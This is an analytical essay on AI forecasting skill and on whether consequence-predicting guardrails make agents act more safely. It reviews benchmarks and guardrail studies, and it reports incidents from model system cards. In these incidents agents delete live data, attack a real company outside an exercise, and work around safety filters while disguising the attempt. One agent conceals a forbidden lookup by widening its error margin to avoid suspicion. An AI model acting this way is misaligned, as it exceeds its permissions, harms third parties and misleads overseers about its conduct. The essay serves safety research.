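By late 2026 the best AI systems could forecast about as well as the best people. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about unprecedented events.

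The forecasting site Metaculus runs its own contests between people and machines. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, bots held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus tournament, including first.

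The ForecastBench result is less certain than the Metaculus one because its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, and the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing current AI systems with superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem. ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed 527 forecasters on the site and found none that reliably beat this price, after allowing for the number of tests. A system could therefore do well on questions with a market price by copying it.

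### Special effort or a stronger model

Specialized forecasting systems have a lead over general-purpose models, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts at about six months. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July, used an older estimate of nine months. The AIA Forecaster's results suggest a similar lead. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that language models' Brier scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year. The AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 0.0145 better than o3's, or about 11 months of progress at that rate, although the two figures come from different sets of questions.

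Training can achieve something similar. On the first of two benchmarks, the trained GLM-4.5-Air roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.626 against 0.624), a much stronger model released about seven months later. On the second, it improved from 0.612 to 0.528, but Sonnet still did better, at 0.497.

These results suggest that work aimed specifically at forecasting can bring improvements forward by six months to a year. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argued that even a few months could matter when AI is improving quickly, so the gain is worthwhile. However, a stronger model soon forecasts just as well and is better at many other things too, so developers have to keep repeating the work to stay ahead.

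It is less clear how the training affected other skills, such as coding, because Ye and colleagues' main experiments measured only forecasting. The experiments do show that forecasting gains can be quite narrow. When the researchers trained the same GLM model with the earlier OpenForecaster method, which uses articles chosen in advance, its score improved on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. In these tests the model had to find its own evidence, and it made fewer searches than before training. Narrow gains help anyone who wants to avoid adding raw capability, but they also make it less likely that forecasting practice will teach an agent to foresee accidents.

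### What improves with general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether supposed measures of AI safety actually measured general capability. They combined dozens of models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, then compared how this score and each safety measure ranked the models. The capability score had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score but 20.1% with *calibration error*, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

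The difference arises because the Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. Suppose two people forecast 100 events, half of which happen. One always says 50%, which is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.25. The other picks the right side 80% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure. This person is overconfident but still gets a better score, 0.17. A better Brier score may therefore come entirely from knowing more.

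Newer data on actual forecasts show a looser connection. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) compares forecasting scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The correlation was 0.68 for ForecastBench and 0.48 for the paper's own test, in which models predict the future of a computer strategy game. More capable models tend to forecast better, but models of similar capability can still differ considerably in how well they forecast.

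More capable models can be worse at judging extreme outcomes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked up to 30 models for ranges of possible values, including a figure that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. In forecasts about a strategy game, stronger models gave better ranges for the near future (a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones for the distant future (−0.42). Stronger models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, as measured by the Brier score (0.45).

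The researchers traced the problem to growth that speeds up and then stops. In simulated epidemics, stronger models recognized the exponential growth more clearly but extended it past the point where a public health measure ended it. When the growth was linear, stronger models did better, even if a similar crash followed. Stronger models also did worse on real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles, though telling them what the data described helped in some cases. When forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but its central estimate followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

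Opus 4.6 was the strongest model in the study, and newer models may do better. But the results give reason to doubt that general progress alone will improve judgment about rare, severe outcomes. Average forecasting accuracy largely does improve with general progress, so developers who want to advance judgment would gain more by working on calibration and extreme outcomes, which are also the parts of forecasting that a reckless agent most needs.

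### World events and one's own side effects

An agent that forecasts elections well may fail to foresee what its next command will do. In a forecasting test, someone has already written the question, but the PocketOS agent would have had to think to ask whether the storage held live data. Forecasters can also read news about an election, while the facts about a company's storage may be in documentation that only its engineers use.

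The agent's action also changes the outcome, so the agent needs to know what its action would cause, and past frequencies may not show this. Suppose a company's records list 1,000 deletions. Engineers checked for a backup before 990 of them, and none of those destroyed data that someone needed. Of the 10 deletions made without checking, 5 did. An agent that relied on the overall rate would estimate a 0.5% risk, even though the risk is 50% if it hasn't checked for a backup.

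Alexander makes a similar distinction between predicting what will happen after an election and predicting what the result will cause. He reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary forecasts. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

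*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of prediction directly, using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, expand and fight. The researchers saved a game, changed one thing, such as the money in a civilization's treasury, and then continued the game both with and without the change. Eleven models had to predict the difference between the two versions. Some changes were placebos that should have had almost no effect.

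Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they were poor at predicting its size. On the main set of games, all eleven did worse than a forecast that the changes would have no effect. They tended to shift their forecasts too much, and many shifted them about as much for a placebo as for a real change. GLM-5.3 was the best at ordinary forecasts of quantities such as military strength but among the weaker models at predicting the direction of a change's effects.

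Models that made better ordinary forecasts did not always give better advice. Li and colleagues had four models advise an agent playing the game. Kimi K3 made the best ordinary forecasts of the four, but its advice lowered the agent's estimated score by 0.66 points compared with letting the agent review its own plan. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the score by 1.40 and 1.28 points.

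Knowledge of the particular system helped a great deal. The researchers gave Sol tools and a manual that described the game's rules and patterns from earlier games. Its score for predicting the size of effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13, where 0 is the score for assuming no effect and 1 is a perfect prediction. Its ordinary forecasts improved much less, from 0.27 to 0.37. For an agent working on a company's servers, reading the documentation may therefore prevent more accidents than extensive practice at forecasting the news.

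This comparison shows that a model can be good at one kind of prediction and poor at the other. It doesn't show whether training on one would improve the other, because Li and colleagues only tested existing models.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could train four identical copies of a model, each with the same computing power. The first would practice forecasting world events. The second would predict every change its own commands would make in simulated computer systems, including changes nobody had requested. The third would practice coding with automatic tests. The fourth would read the same news as the first but be rewarded only for correct formatting, which would show how much the reading alone contributed.

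All four would then take the same tests of forecasting, coding and side effects. In the side-effects test, they would work on unfamiliar computer systems, list possible side effects without being given any, and assign a probability to each. The researchers could learn what each command caused by running it in one copy of the system and comparing the result with an untouched copy. They should include many dangerous commands, since randomly chosen ones would rarely do harm, and use the logarithmic score, which penalizes a missed risk much more heavily than the Brier score does.

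The tests would need to be large. With 230 events, the margin of error on the trained GLM model's Brier score was about half the size of its improvement. Measuring a spillover into another skill a tenth as large as that improvement, with the same relative precision, could take about a hundred times as many cases. Simulated computer systems could supply that many, but world events would take much longer to collect.

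Researchers could compare gains on different tests by converting them into months of ordinary progress, using the scores of general-purpose models released over the previous few years. Suppose the forecasting practice improved the prediction of side effects by 12 months' worth and coding by 3. In the earlier example, judgment arrives a year too late. If coding stands in for the dangerous skill in that example, the period of exposure would shrink from a year to three months. If coding also improved by 12 months' worth, the exposure would still last a year, as the skeptics fear. If the practice improved only forecasts of world events, developers would have to teach agents about side effects directly. The second copy's coding score would show how much raw capability that teaching adds.

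## Whether predicting consequences makes agents act more safely

An agent that can list a command's side effects may still run the command, so foresight prevents accidents only if it changes what the agent does. Earlier agents used lookahead mainly to finish more tasks, but in 2026 several research groups built safety systems that use it to find dangerous actions and stop them. The first results were very good. Later tests suggest that forecasts help less reliably than those results imply, and that an agent can look safer simply because it gets less done.

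### From a forecast to an action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a software project running. The project needs a different version of the programming language Python from the one on the computer, so the agent proposes to change the computer's main copy. A world model predicts that the project will run, but that other programs that depend on the old version will break and someone may have to reinstall the whole system. A harm predictor compares these predictions with a set of safety rules and gives the action a risk score. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the safety system blocks it or asks the agent to revise it, for instance by giving the project its own copy of Python. The revised action then goes through the same checks.

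A check of the action alone would probably allow it, because changing a software version is a routine repair. The harm comes later and affects programs the agent wasn't asked about.

Each step can fail separately. The world model may not represent the other programs, the harm predictor may not classify their failure as harm, or the agent may respond to a warning by proposing something just as dangerous. Wang and colleagues point out that a world model can keep all the information needed for a task but lose information needed for safety. For example, a model that has learned to predict whether the project will run may represent two computers identically, even if only one of them has other programs that depend on the old version.

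### Three guardrails

SafePred, which appeared in February, prompts a general-purpose language model to act as both world model and harm predictor. The model predicts how the screen will change next and how the agent's proposed action will affect the rest of the task. It predicts the long-term effects directly instead of simulating each step, because errors accumulate from one simulated step to the next. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises both the action and its overall plan.

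SafePred raised the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent followed the safety rules from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a test of agents that operate a computer. On WASP, which plants an attacker's instructions in web pages, the share rose from 55% to 98%. The agent also completed more tasks (35% instead of 22% on OS-Harm), so the safety gain did not come only from the agent doing less.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that forecasts in numbers instead of words. A small network keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and predicts how the proposed action will change it. DreamGuard uses this prediction to estimate the risk of immediate harm and the risk that the agent is drifting toward harm. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. Only the last step exposes the file, but the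 earlier steps can already raise DreamGuard's estimate of the risk of drift. DreamGuard allows, holds or blocks each action in about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. Unlike SafePred, DreamGuard can't suggest a safer action.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on part of the SafetyDrift benchmark. On the rest, it intervened before the first harmful action in 96% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 4% of safe ones. Judging from the percentages, this test probably had only 27 runs of each kind. On three benchmarks it wasn't trained on, DreamGuard detected 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones.

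Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on SafetyDrift, where it flagged 37% of the unsafe runs and 44% of the safe ones. They were evaluating a competitor, but the result is a reason to doubt that a predictor relying on written instructions will do as well on a new test as on the one its designers chose.

For *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to forecast first and judge afterwards. They simulated agents at work, cut each record at a decision point and hid the rest. The model wrote several forecasts of the hidden part, and each earned the reward

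$$r = (1-\lambda)S + \lambda u$$

Here *S* measures how closely the forecast matched what happened, and *u* measures how well the model judged the agent's safety after reading that forecast. With *λ* at 0.5, a forecast had to be both accurate and useful to get the highest score.

Across four benchmarks, harm occurred in an average of 7% of dangerous test cases with the guardrail, compared with 23% for six other guardrails and 40% with no guardrail. The largest improvement was on LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents recognize risks while planning long tasks. The harm rate there fell from 84% to 8%. On a separate benchmark, agents completed 68% of harmless tasks with or without the guardrail. The researchers didn't report results on harmless tasks for LPS-Bench, so a guardrail that blocked nearly everything would have scored at least as well there.

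### What the forecast adds

Researchers can learn more about foresight by removing the forecasts from a guardrail than by removing the whole guardrail. When Xiong and colleagues trained their model without the forecasting task, harm on three benchmarks rose from 7% to 15%, and the completion of harmless tasks fell from 68% to 53%. Harm rose most on LPS-Bench, from 8% to 21%. If forecasts had merely made the guard more cautious, one would expect the completion of harmless tasks to rise without them.

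They also gave the guard a summary of what actually happened next, which lowered harm from 7% to 5%. Most of the remaining harm was therefore caused by something other than wrong forecasts, such as poor judgments of outcomes the guard had already been given. Each version of the model was trained only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

In DreamGuard, the main benefit of foresight was fewer false alarms. On one benchmark, a version that scored the current state instead of the predicted one detected almost as many unsafe runs (76% versus 77%), but its false alarms rose from 10% to 25%. A version whose world model had no initial training caught every unsafe run but flagged 92% of the safe ones.

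The evidence for SafePred's long-range foresight is thin. On the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, compliance with the safety rules rose from 93.2% to 100%. The percentages imply 44 such tasks, so the improvement amounts to three tasks. A general safety warning in the agent's instructions also brought compliance to 100% without any forecasts, but the agent then completed only one task.

### Optional and enforced predictions

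Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined how forecasts affect an agent's actions. Their predictor was a language model with written instructions, as in SafePred, and they compared three settings. With no prediction, the agent works as usual. With optional predictions, it can request a forecast but need not follow it. With enforced predictions, a gate checks each eligible action and returns the risky ones for revision.

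The experiments used two simulated environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital work, such as filing reports, with limits on which tools, resources and information the agent may use. It gives three scores out of 100. Safety adherence falls when the agent breaches a limit, action validity measures whether it used suitable tools and no more than it needed, and task completion measures how much of the job it finished. IS-Bench consists of household tasks. It records how many tasks the agent completed, how many it completed safely, and how many of its attempted actions failed. It also gives a safe completion rate that excludes tasks whose outcome the test couldn't determine.

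The table gives safety adherence and then task completion on the digital tasks.

| Agent | No prediction | Optional | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Requiring agents to predict consequences made all four safer here, by 3 to 10 points, but two of them finished noticeably less work. Action validity changed by less than 3 points. The household results were worse. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but it fell for the other three agents, including from 28% to 21% for GLM. GPT-5.6-Terra's share of failed actions rose from 6% to 13%. The second rate of safe completion rose for both Gemini and GPT-5.6-Terra.

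The enforced checks also increased average token use 6.3-fold on digital tasks, from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens per task, and 3.2-fold on household tasks.

Optional predictions lowered Qwen's safety adherence from 76.8 to 73.4. Its score without predictions varied by 2 points between sets of runs, so a single drop of this size could be due to chance. But when Zhao and colleagues had two other models make the predictions, the score also fell, by 5.9 and 4.8 points.

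The agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of digital tasks, and changed their next action after about nine in ten forecasts. But their recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was between 0% and 20%. They rarely requested forecasts in the household tasks, and GPT-5.6-Terra never did.

Agents can misuse even perfect forecasts. Qian and colleagues let agents try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost all of them, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring agents to use the copy made the results worse still. Agents that consulted it many times tended to fail, often because they kept replanning without making progress, though difficult tasks may also have prompted more consultations. The experiments measured only success, so they don't show whether agents would misuse warnings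 about harm in the same way.

### Caution without understanding

Zhao and colleagues then changed the information the agent received from the enforced gate. In one version they inverted the predictions, so the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be dangerous. In another they ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the real result. The table again gives safety adherence, then task completion.

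| Agent | No prediction | Normal predictions | Real results | Inverted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 | 90.1 / 13.7 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 87.4 / 19.8 |

All three agents got their best safety scores when the predictions were inverted. This is probably because most actions in a workflow are harmless, so the inverted gate blocks most of the work. For example, an agent that can't open a customer's file can't go on to publish it. The safety score subtracts points for breaches, so an agent that does almost nothing loses very few points.

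A crude correction is to divide the safety points an agent loses by its completion score. Qwen loses 0.28 safety points per point of completion with no predictions, 0.18 with normal ones and 0.72 with inverted ones. By this measure the inverted gate is by far the worst of the three, as expected, though a company that counted only incidents would rank it best.

The other alterations are harder to interpret. In one, the researchers replaced the gate's explanations with unrelated sentences, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders, but kept the original verdict on each action. The gate still blocked actions the predictor had classified as dangerous, and the agent lost only the advice on what to do instead. Qwen's safety adherence rose to 88.6 and its completion fell to 71.9. The researchers take this as a sign that safety gains can persist without informative predictions.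 Qwen could act safely without relevant explanations, but its safety may still have depended on the predictions behind the verdicts. With Gemini, unrelated or damaged explanations lowered both scores.

Gemini also provides the study's best evidence that better information helps. When it received real results instead of normal predictions, its safety adherence rose by 10 points and it finished slightly more work. Qwen and GLM were no safer with real results. All three agents still committed some breaches, partly because an accurate report on one action doesn't prevent a bad decision several actions later.

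### Missed risks and false reassurance

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately by giving seven models the beginnings of recorded runs. The models had to predict whether a particular action would break a rule, up to six actions ahead in digital work and three in household tasks. Several had high accuracy but low *recall*, the share of risky actions that a predictor flags. If 5 in 100 actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

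For several models, recall fell sharply beyond the first action, though it sometimes partly recovered later. The Qwen Team's simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, was steadier than most. The guard that Xiong and colleagues trained had a similar weakness. Harm occurred in 28% of cases on average when the guard had access to only the first quarter of each run, compared with 7% when it had access to everything up to the action. A guardrail that checks every action has more chances to prevent harm as the danger approaches, but they come too late if an early action, such as replacing the computer's main copy of Python, has already done the damage.

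A predictor that misses many risks will often rate a dangerous action as safe, and an agent may take that rating as permission. In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, an agent about to file a compliance report asked for a forecast because the filing was irreversible. The forecast put the risk at zero, the agent filed the report, and the test recorded a breach of an access rule.

Another agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip, but the simulation didn't support that. The agent proposed pouring again. The predictor identified the same hazard but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action. The agent failed both the safety check and the task. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such failures are.

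One possible reason optional forecasts make an agent less safe is that a reassuring forecast leads it to skip its own checks. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposed irreversible actions are harmful, and its own checks catch 70% of those, so 3% of its proposals still cause harm. The agent is then given a predictor that catches 40% of the harmful actions. If it keeps making its own checks and the two miss different cases independently, harm falls to 1.8%. If it skips its own checks whenever the predictor forecasts no harm, harm rises to 6%, twice the rate without a predictor. Agents do make such checks. For example, one of Zhao and colleagues' agents had no predictor but still switched off an electric fan before cleaning it.

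Qian and colleagues found a related problem, mostly in questions about images. Models tended to use simulation to confirm their first guess, and when that guess was wrong, a vague request based on it could produce a simulation that seemed to support the guess. They suggest having the agent simulate several possibilities and compare them. For the compliance report, the agent would forecast what would happen if it filed the report, had a colleague review it, or waited, instead of asking only whether filing was safe.

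### How far the results reach

Zhao and colleagues tested mostly mid-sized models, which are weaker than the best available in late 2026. Stronger agents may predict consequences better and use their predictions better. But the GPT-5 models, the exception in Qian and colleagues' experiments, gained only one or two percentage points on average from the simulator.

The studies also relied on simulated tasks. A real company's systems contain undocumented connections that test designers wouldn't think to include, so real consequences are probably harder to predict. But engineers can often try a risky change on a copy of a real system, so the agent can use the actual result instead of predicting it.

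The results from Zhao and colleagues are the strongest evidence against predictors that rely on written instructions. They didn't test DreamGuard or the guard from JANUS, both trained on examples of agents going wrong. Training might also help agents use their own forecasts. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for accurate predictions and uses the Brier score to penalize misplaced confidence, but the method is meant to help agents complete more tasks rather than act more safely.

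In many of the benchmarks, an attacker plants instructions for the agent to find. A guardrail can often recognize such instructions without predicting anything, so blocking these attacks is weak evidence that predicting consequences makes agents less reckless. The tests of delayed risks in LPS-Bench and OS-Harm are more relevant, but there was a large improvement only on LPS-Bench.

### Separating foresight from blocking

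To measure how much foresight helps, researchers should compare guardrails that block the same number of actions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and each guardrail blocks 100. A guardrail that blocks at random would stop about 5 of the harmful actions. One that recognizes dangerous-looking commands might stop 25, and one that also predicts the results of commands might stop 40. Foresight would then account for 15 of the prevented accidents, but researchers who compared the last guardrail only with an unguarded agent would attribute all 40 to foresight.

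Foresight should also help more as it becomes more accurate. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent increasingly accurate forecasts. If harm fell while the agent completed as much work and had as many actions blocked as before, caution alone couldn't explain the improvement.

Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, ran a small version of this test in artificial systems of 10 or 20 linked variables. An action sets one or two variables, and harm may appear in a different variable up to three steps later. A planner simulates six possible actions, rejects those it expects to cause harm, and declines to act if none remain. Madapathi knew the true rules of each system, so he could place every planner on a scale:

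$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{perfect}}}{v_{\text{none}} - v_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Here *v* is the planner's rate of safety violations, *v*<sub>perfect</sub> is the rate for a planner that knows the true rules, and *v*<sub>none</sub> is the rate for one that assumes its actions change nothing. Lower scores are better. In the larger systems, the planner with the most accurate predictor scored 0.41, while the others scored between 0.53 and 0.81. It reached its goals about as often as the best of the others, so its lower score didn't come from refusing to act.

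The experiment used no language models, and even its best planner was far from perfect. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier version's claim of a 36-fold reduction in violations, because the original task had tested predictors' ability to handle values outside their training range rather than their foresight.

A similar test for language-model agents could use pairs of computer systems in which the same command is harmless in one and destructive in the other. The agent could learn which is which by reading the documentation. A guardrail that blocked every deletion would prevent the damage but fail the harmless half of the tasks. If a guardrail allowed only the harmless commands, and inverting its forecasts made it allow only the destructive ones, the forecasts would clearly be responsible for preventing the damage.

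## Whether reckless actions come from poor foresight or weak restraint

A better forecast can't prevent an accident if the agent already expected the damage and went ahead. Developers therefore need to know whether real accidents come from poor foresight or weak restraint before they decide what to improve.

Suppose that 20 of 100 accidents happen only because agents fail to foresee the damage, and 50 happen only because agents foresee it and act anyway. The other 30 involve moderate faults of both kinds, and fixing either one would prevent the accident. Perfect foresight would prevent 50 accidents, and full restraint would prevent 80. If the 20 and the 50 were swapped, improving foresight would be the better choice.

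Much of the available evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published accounts of reckless actions by its own models. For some of these actions, it has also published readings of the models' internal activity.

### One request that stopped everyone's work

One incident already mentioned could reflect either poor foresight or weak restraint. A researcher asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end a single evaluation, and it ended everyone's, despite warnings to be careful. The model may not have realized that its command would affect other people's evaluations, in which case a forecast of the result would have helped. Or it may have realized this and gone ahead because the command was quick. Complete ignorance is less likely because the model had been warned of the danger. But people sometimes type the wrong command after a warning they believe they have heeded, so the warnings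 don't rule out poor foresight.

Anthropic calls the action reckless, but explains in a footnote that it uses the word loosely, for cases where a model appears to ignore common-sense or explicit safety constraints. The word generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning or risk assessment, so it leaves the cause of the action open.

### How often models do this

Anthropic built a test in which a model takes over a half-finished job on a simulated production system, where a second model generates the results of its commands. The job is hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and nobody is available to answer questions. The final version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of trials. It was ineffective in another 0.5%, giving up without properly looking for a safe solution. It did better on both measures than every earlier model tested, including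 Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS accident.

In another comparison, researchers took records of real coding sessions at Anthropic in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, cut each record just before that action, and had both models choose what to do next. Mythos Preview was less destructive in both sets of sessions, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on which model the sessions came from.

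In a similar test in June 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to affect more than local code, such as a shared database. Such behavior was rare in ordinary work, where Anthropic flagged 1% to 2% of sessions.

These rates are useful for comparing models but don't identify the cause. A model could reach 0.3% because it predicts damage well, because it holds back from anything that looks forbidden, or for both reasons.

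### Signs that the models knew

Anthropic's researchers looked for the cause by examining the internal activity of early versions of Mythos Preview during unwanted actions. Their tools included a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into "features" that each tend to respond to a recognizable idea, such as a security risk. They also used an activation verbalizer, which translates the activity into a short description. Anthropic reports that features related to breaking rules and to security risks were often active during these actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of such awareness.

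In one session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that this was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features related to cheating became strongly active. The model then submitted the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. This concealment is evidence that the model recognized it had done something unacceptable, since an agent has little reason to hide what it considers acceptable.

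The system card for Mythos 5 contains a similar finding. Anthropic writes without qualification in the summary that the model is aware that its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive, but the detailed findings limit this to "some cases". In one case, the model tried to get around instructions that prohibited direct internet access. It described the attempt in its written reasoning as a connection check, while readings of its internal activity described a deliberate way past a filter.

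Restraint includes holding back from forbidden actions, so an agent that knowingly breaks a rule has weak restraint in at least that respect. It doesn't follow that the agent expected any damage.

### A broken rule and an expected loss

A driver who goes 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone usually knows the limit and expects no accident, but he brakes if he sees a child about to step into the road. He has too little respect for the rule, yet he still acts differently when he foresees harm. Similarly, an AI agent might ignore a rule against deleting storage but stop if it learned that the storage held a company's customer records.

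In a simulated vending-machine business run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, Claude Fable 5 knew that some of its conduct was wrong but correctly expected it to cause no real harm. According to Anthropic, the model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but pursued it anyway. It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were simulated. However, it refused to commit insurance fraud even under pressure, so some of its restraint did not depend on expecting real victims.

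An internal sign of rule-breaking also doesn't necessarily show that a model believes it is doing something wrong. When a safety check blocked an early version of Mythos Preview, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate and then tried to work around it. Features related to policy violations and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model saw the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

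The researchers also changed the strength of a feature for unsafe and risky code while the model was searching for credentials it hadn't been given. Strengthening the feature made the model stop and refuse. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered that approach and used ordinary means instead. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehavior more common, and only a larger one led to refusals. An active feature may therefore represent either a warning that the model overrode or just the idea of the forbidden action.

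Anthropic cautions that the tool it used to put Mythos 5's internal activity into words can hallucinate, so its readings may be wrong. Even an accurate reading shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

An active rule-breaking feature may be only weak evidence that an agent expected damage, because an agent can recognize a forbidden command without knowing what the command will destroy. Suppose the feature is active in 90% of cases where an agent expects damage and in 60% of cases where it doesn't. Learning that the feature was active should then raise the probability that the agent expected damage from 50% to 60%. The real percentages are unknown, but the reading would be strong evidence only if the feature were active much less often when agents don't expect damage.

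### Ignorance and accident

The PocketOS agent broke an instruction not to run destructive commands, so its restraint failed too. But there is no good evidence that it expected to erase the live database. Its later statement that it had guessed is consistent with the facts but is weak evidence, for the reason Live Science gave.

Another deletion is easier to diagnose because researchers could rerun parts of the exercise that led to it. A configuration error had connected a cybersecurity exercise to the real internet, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, deleting some of the company's records. Anthropic found that the model knew the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, and almost never questioned that assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less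 often.

This incident therefore happened partly because the model lacked a fact about permission, which forecasting the damage would not have supplied. Anthropic still considers the attack reckless because the model attacked a system it believed was real without checking whether it was allowed to.

Other failures may have no stable cause. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into two parts:

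$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is a tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Failures due mostly to bias look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, while those due mostly to variance resemble industrial accidents. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

Suppose an agent faces the same situation many times and wrongly deletes data in a fraction *p* of them. If a deletion counts as 1 and correct behavior as 0, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). They add up to *p*, so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of that total, is 1 − *p*. This makes the incoherence 98% for an agent that deletes the data in 2% of attempts and 10% for one that deletes it in 90% of attempts.

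Mythos Preview's 0.3% failure rate could mean that the model fails occasionally in every situation, or that it fails every time in 3 situations out of 1,000. Only repeated trials of the same situation would show which. If the model always fails in certain situations, developers can study those and train against them, but scattered failures are better handled by a check on every irreversible action.

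The replayed coding sessions suggest considerable inconsistency. Each record led up to an action that one of the models had taken, yet each model acted destructively in fewer than half of the replays. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that, in a synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. Variance's share of the error can rise while the total error falls, but the finding is a reason to expect that some accidents in larger models will not come from a consistent disregard for harm.

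### Foresight that the agent has but doesn't use

An agent may act inconsistently because it thinks about a risk only some of the time. In replays of destructive sessions, Anthropic found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was less likely to do damage when it reasoned before acting, apparently because reasoning drew its attention to the risks. When the researchers strengthened internal patterns associated with being cautious or analytical, the model reasoned more and did less damage. Strengthening patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed had the opposite effect.

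A model that finds a risk after a moment's thought already has the necessary foresight but doesn't habitually use it. Requiring it to pause before irreversible actions might help much more than extra practice at prediction, which would make little difference.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provide some of the strongest evidence that knowing about harm may not be enough to prevent reckless actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that during a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation with internet access, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) calls the incident serious but reports that it caused no real-world harm.

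Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

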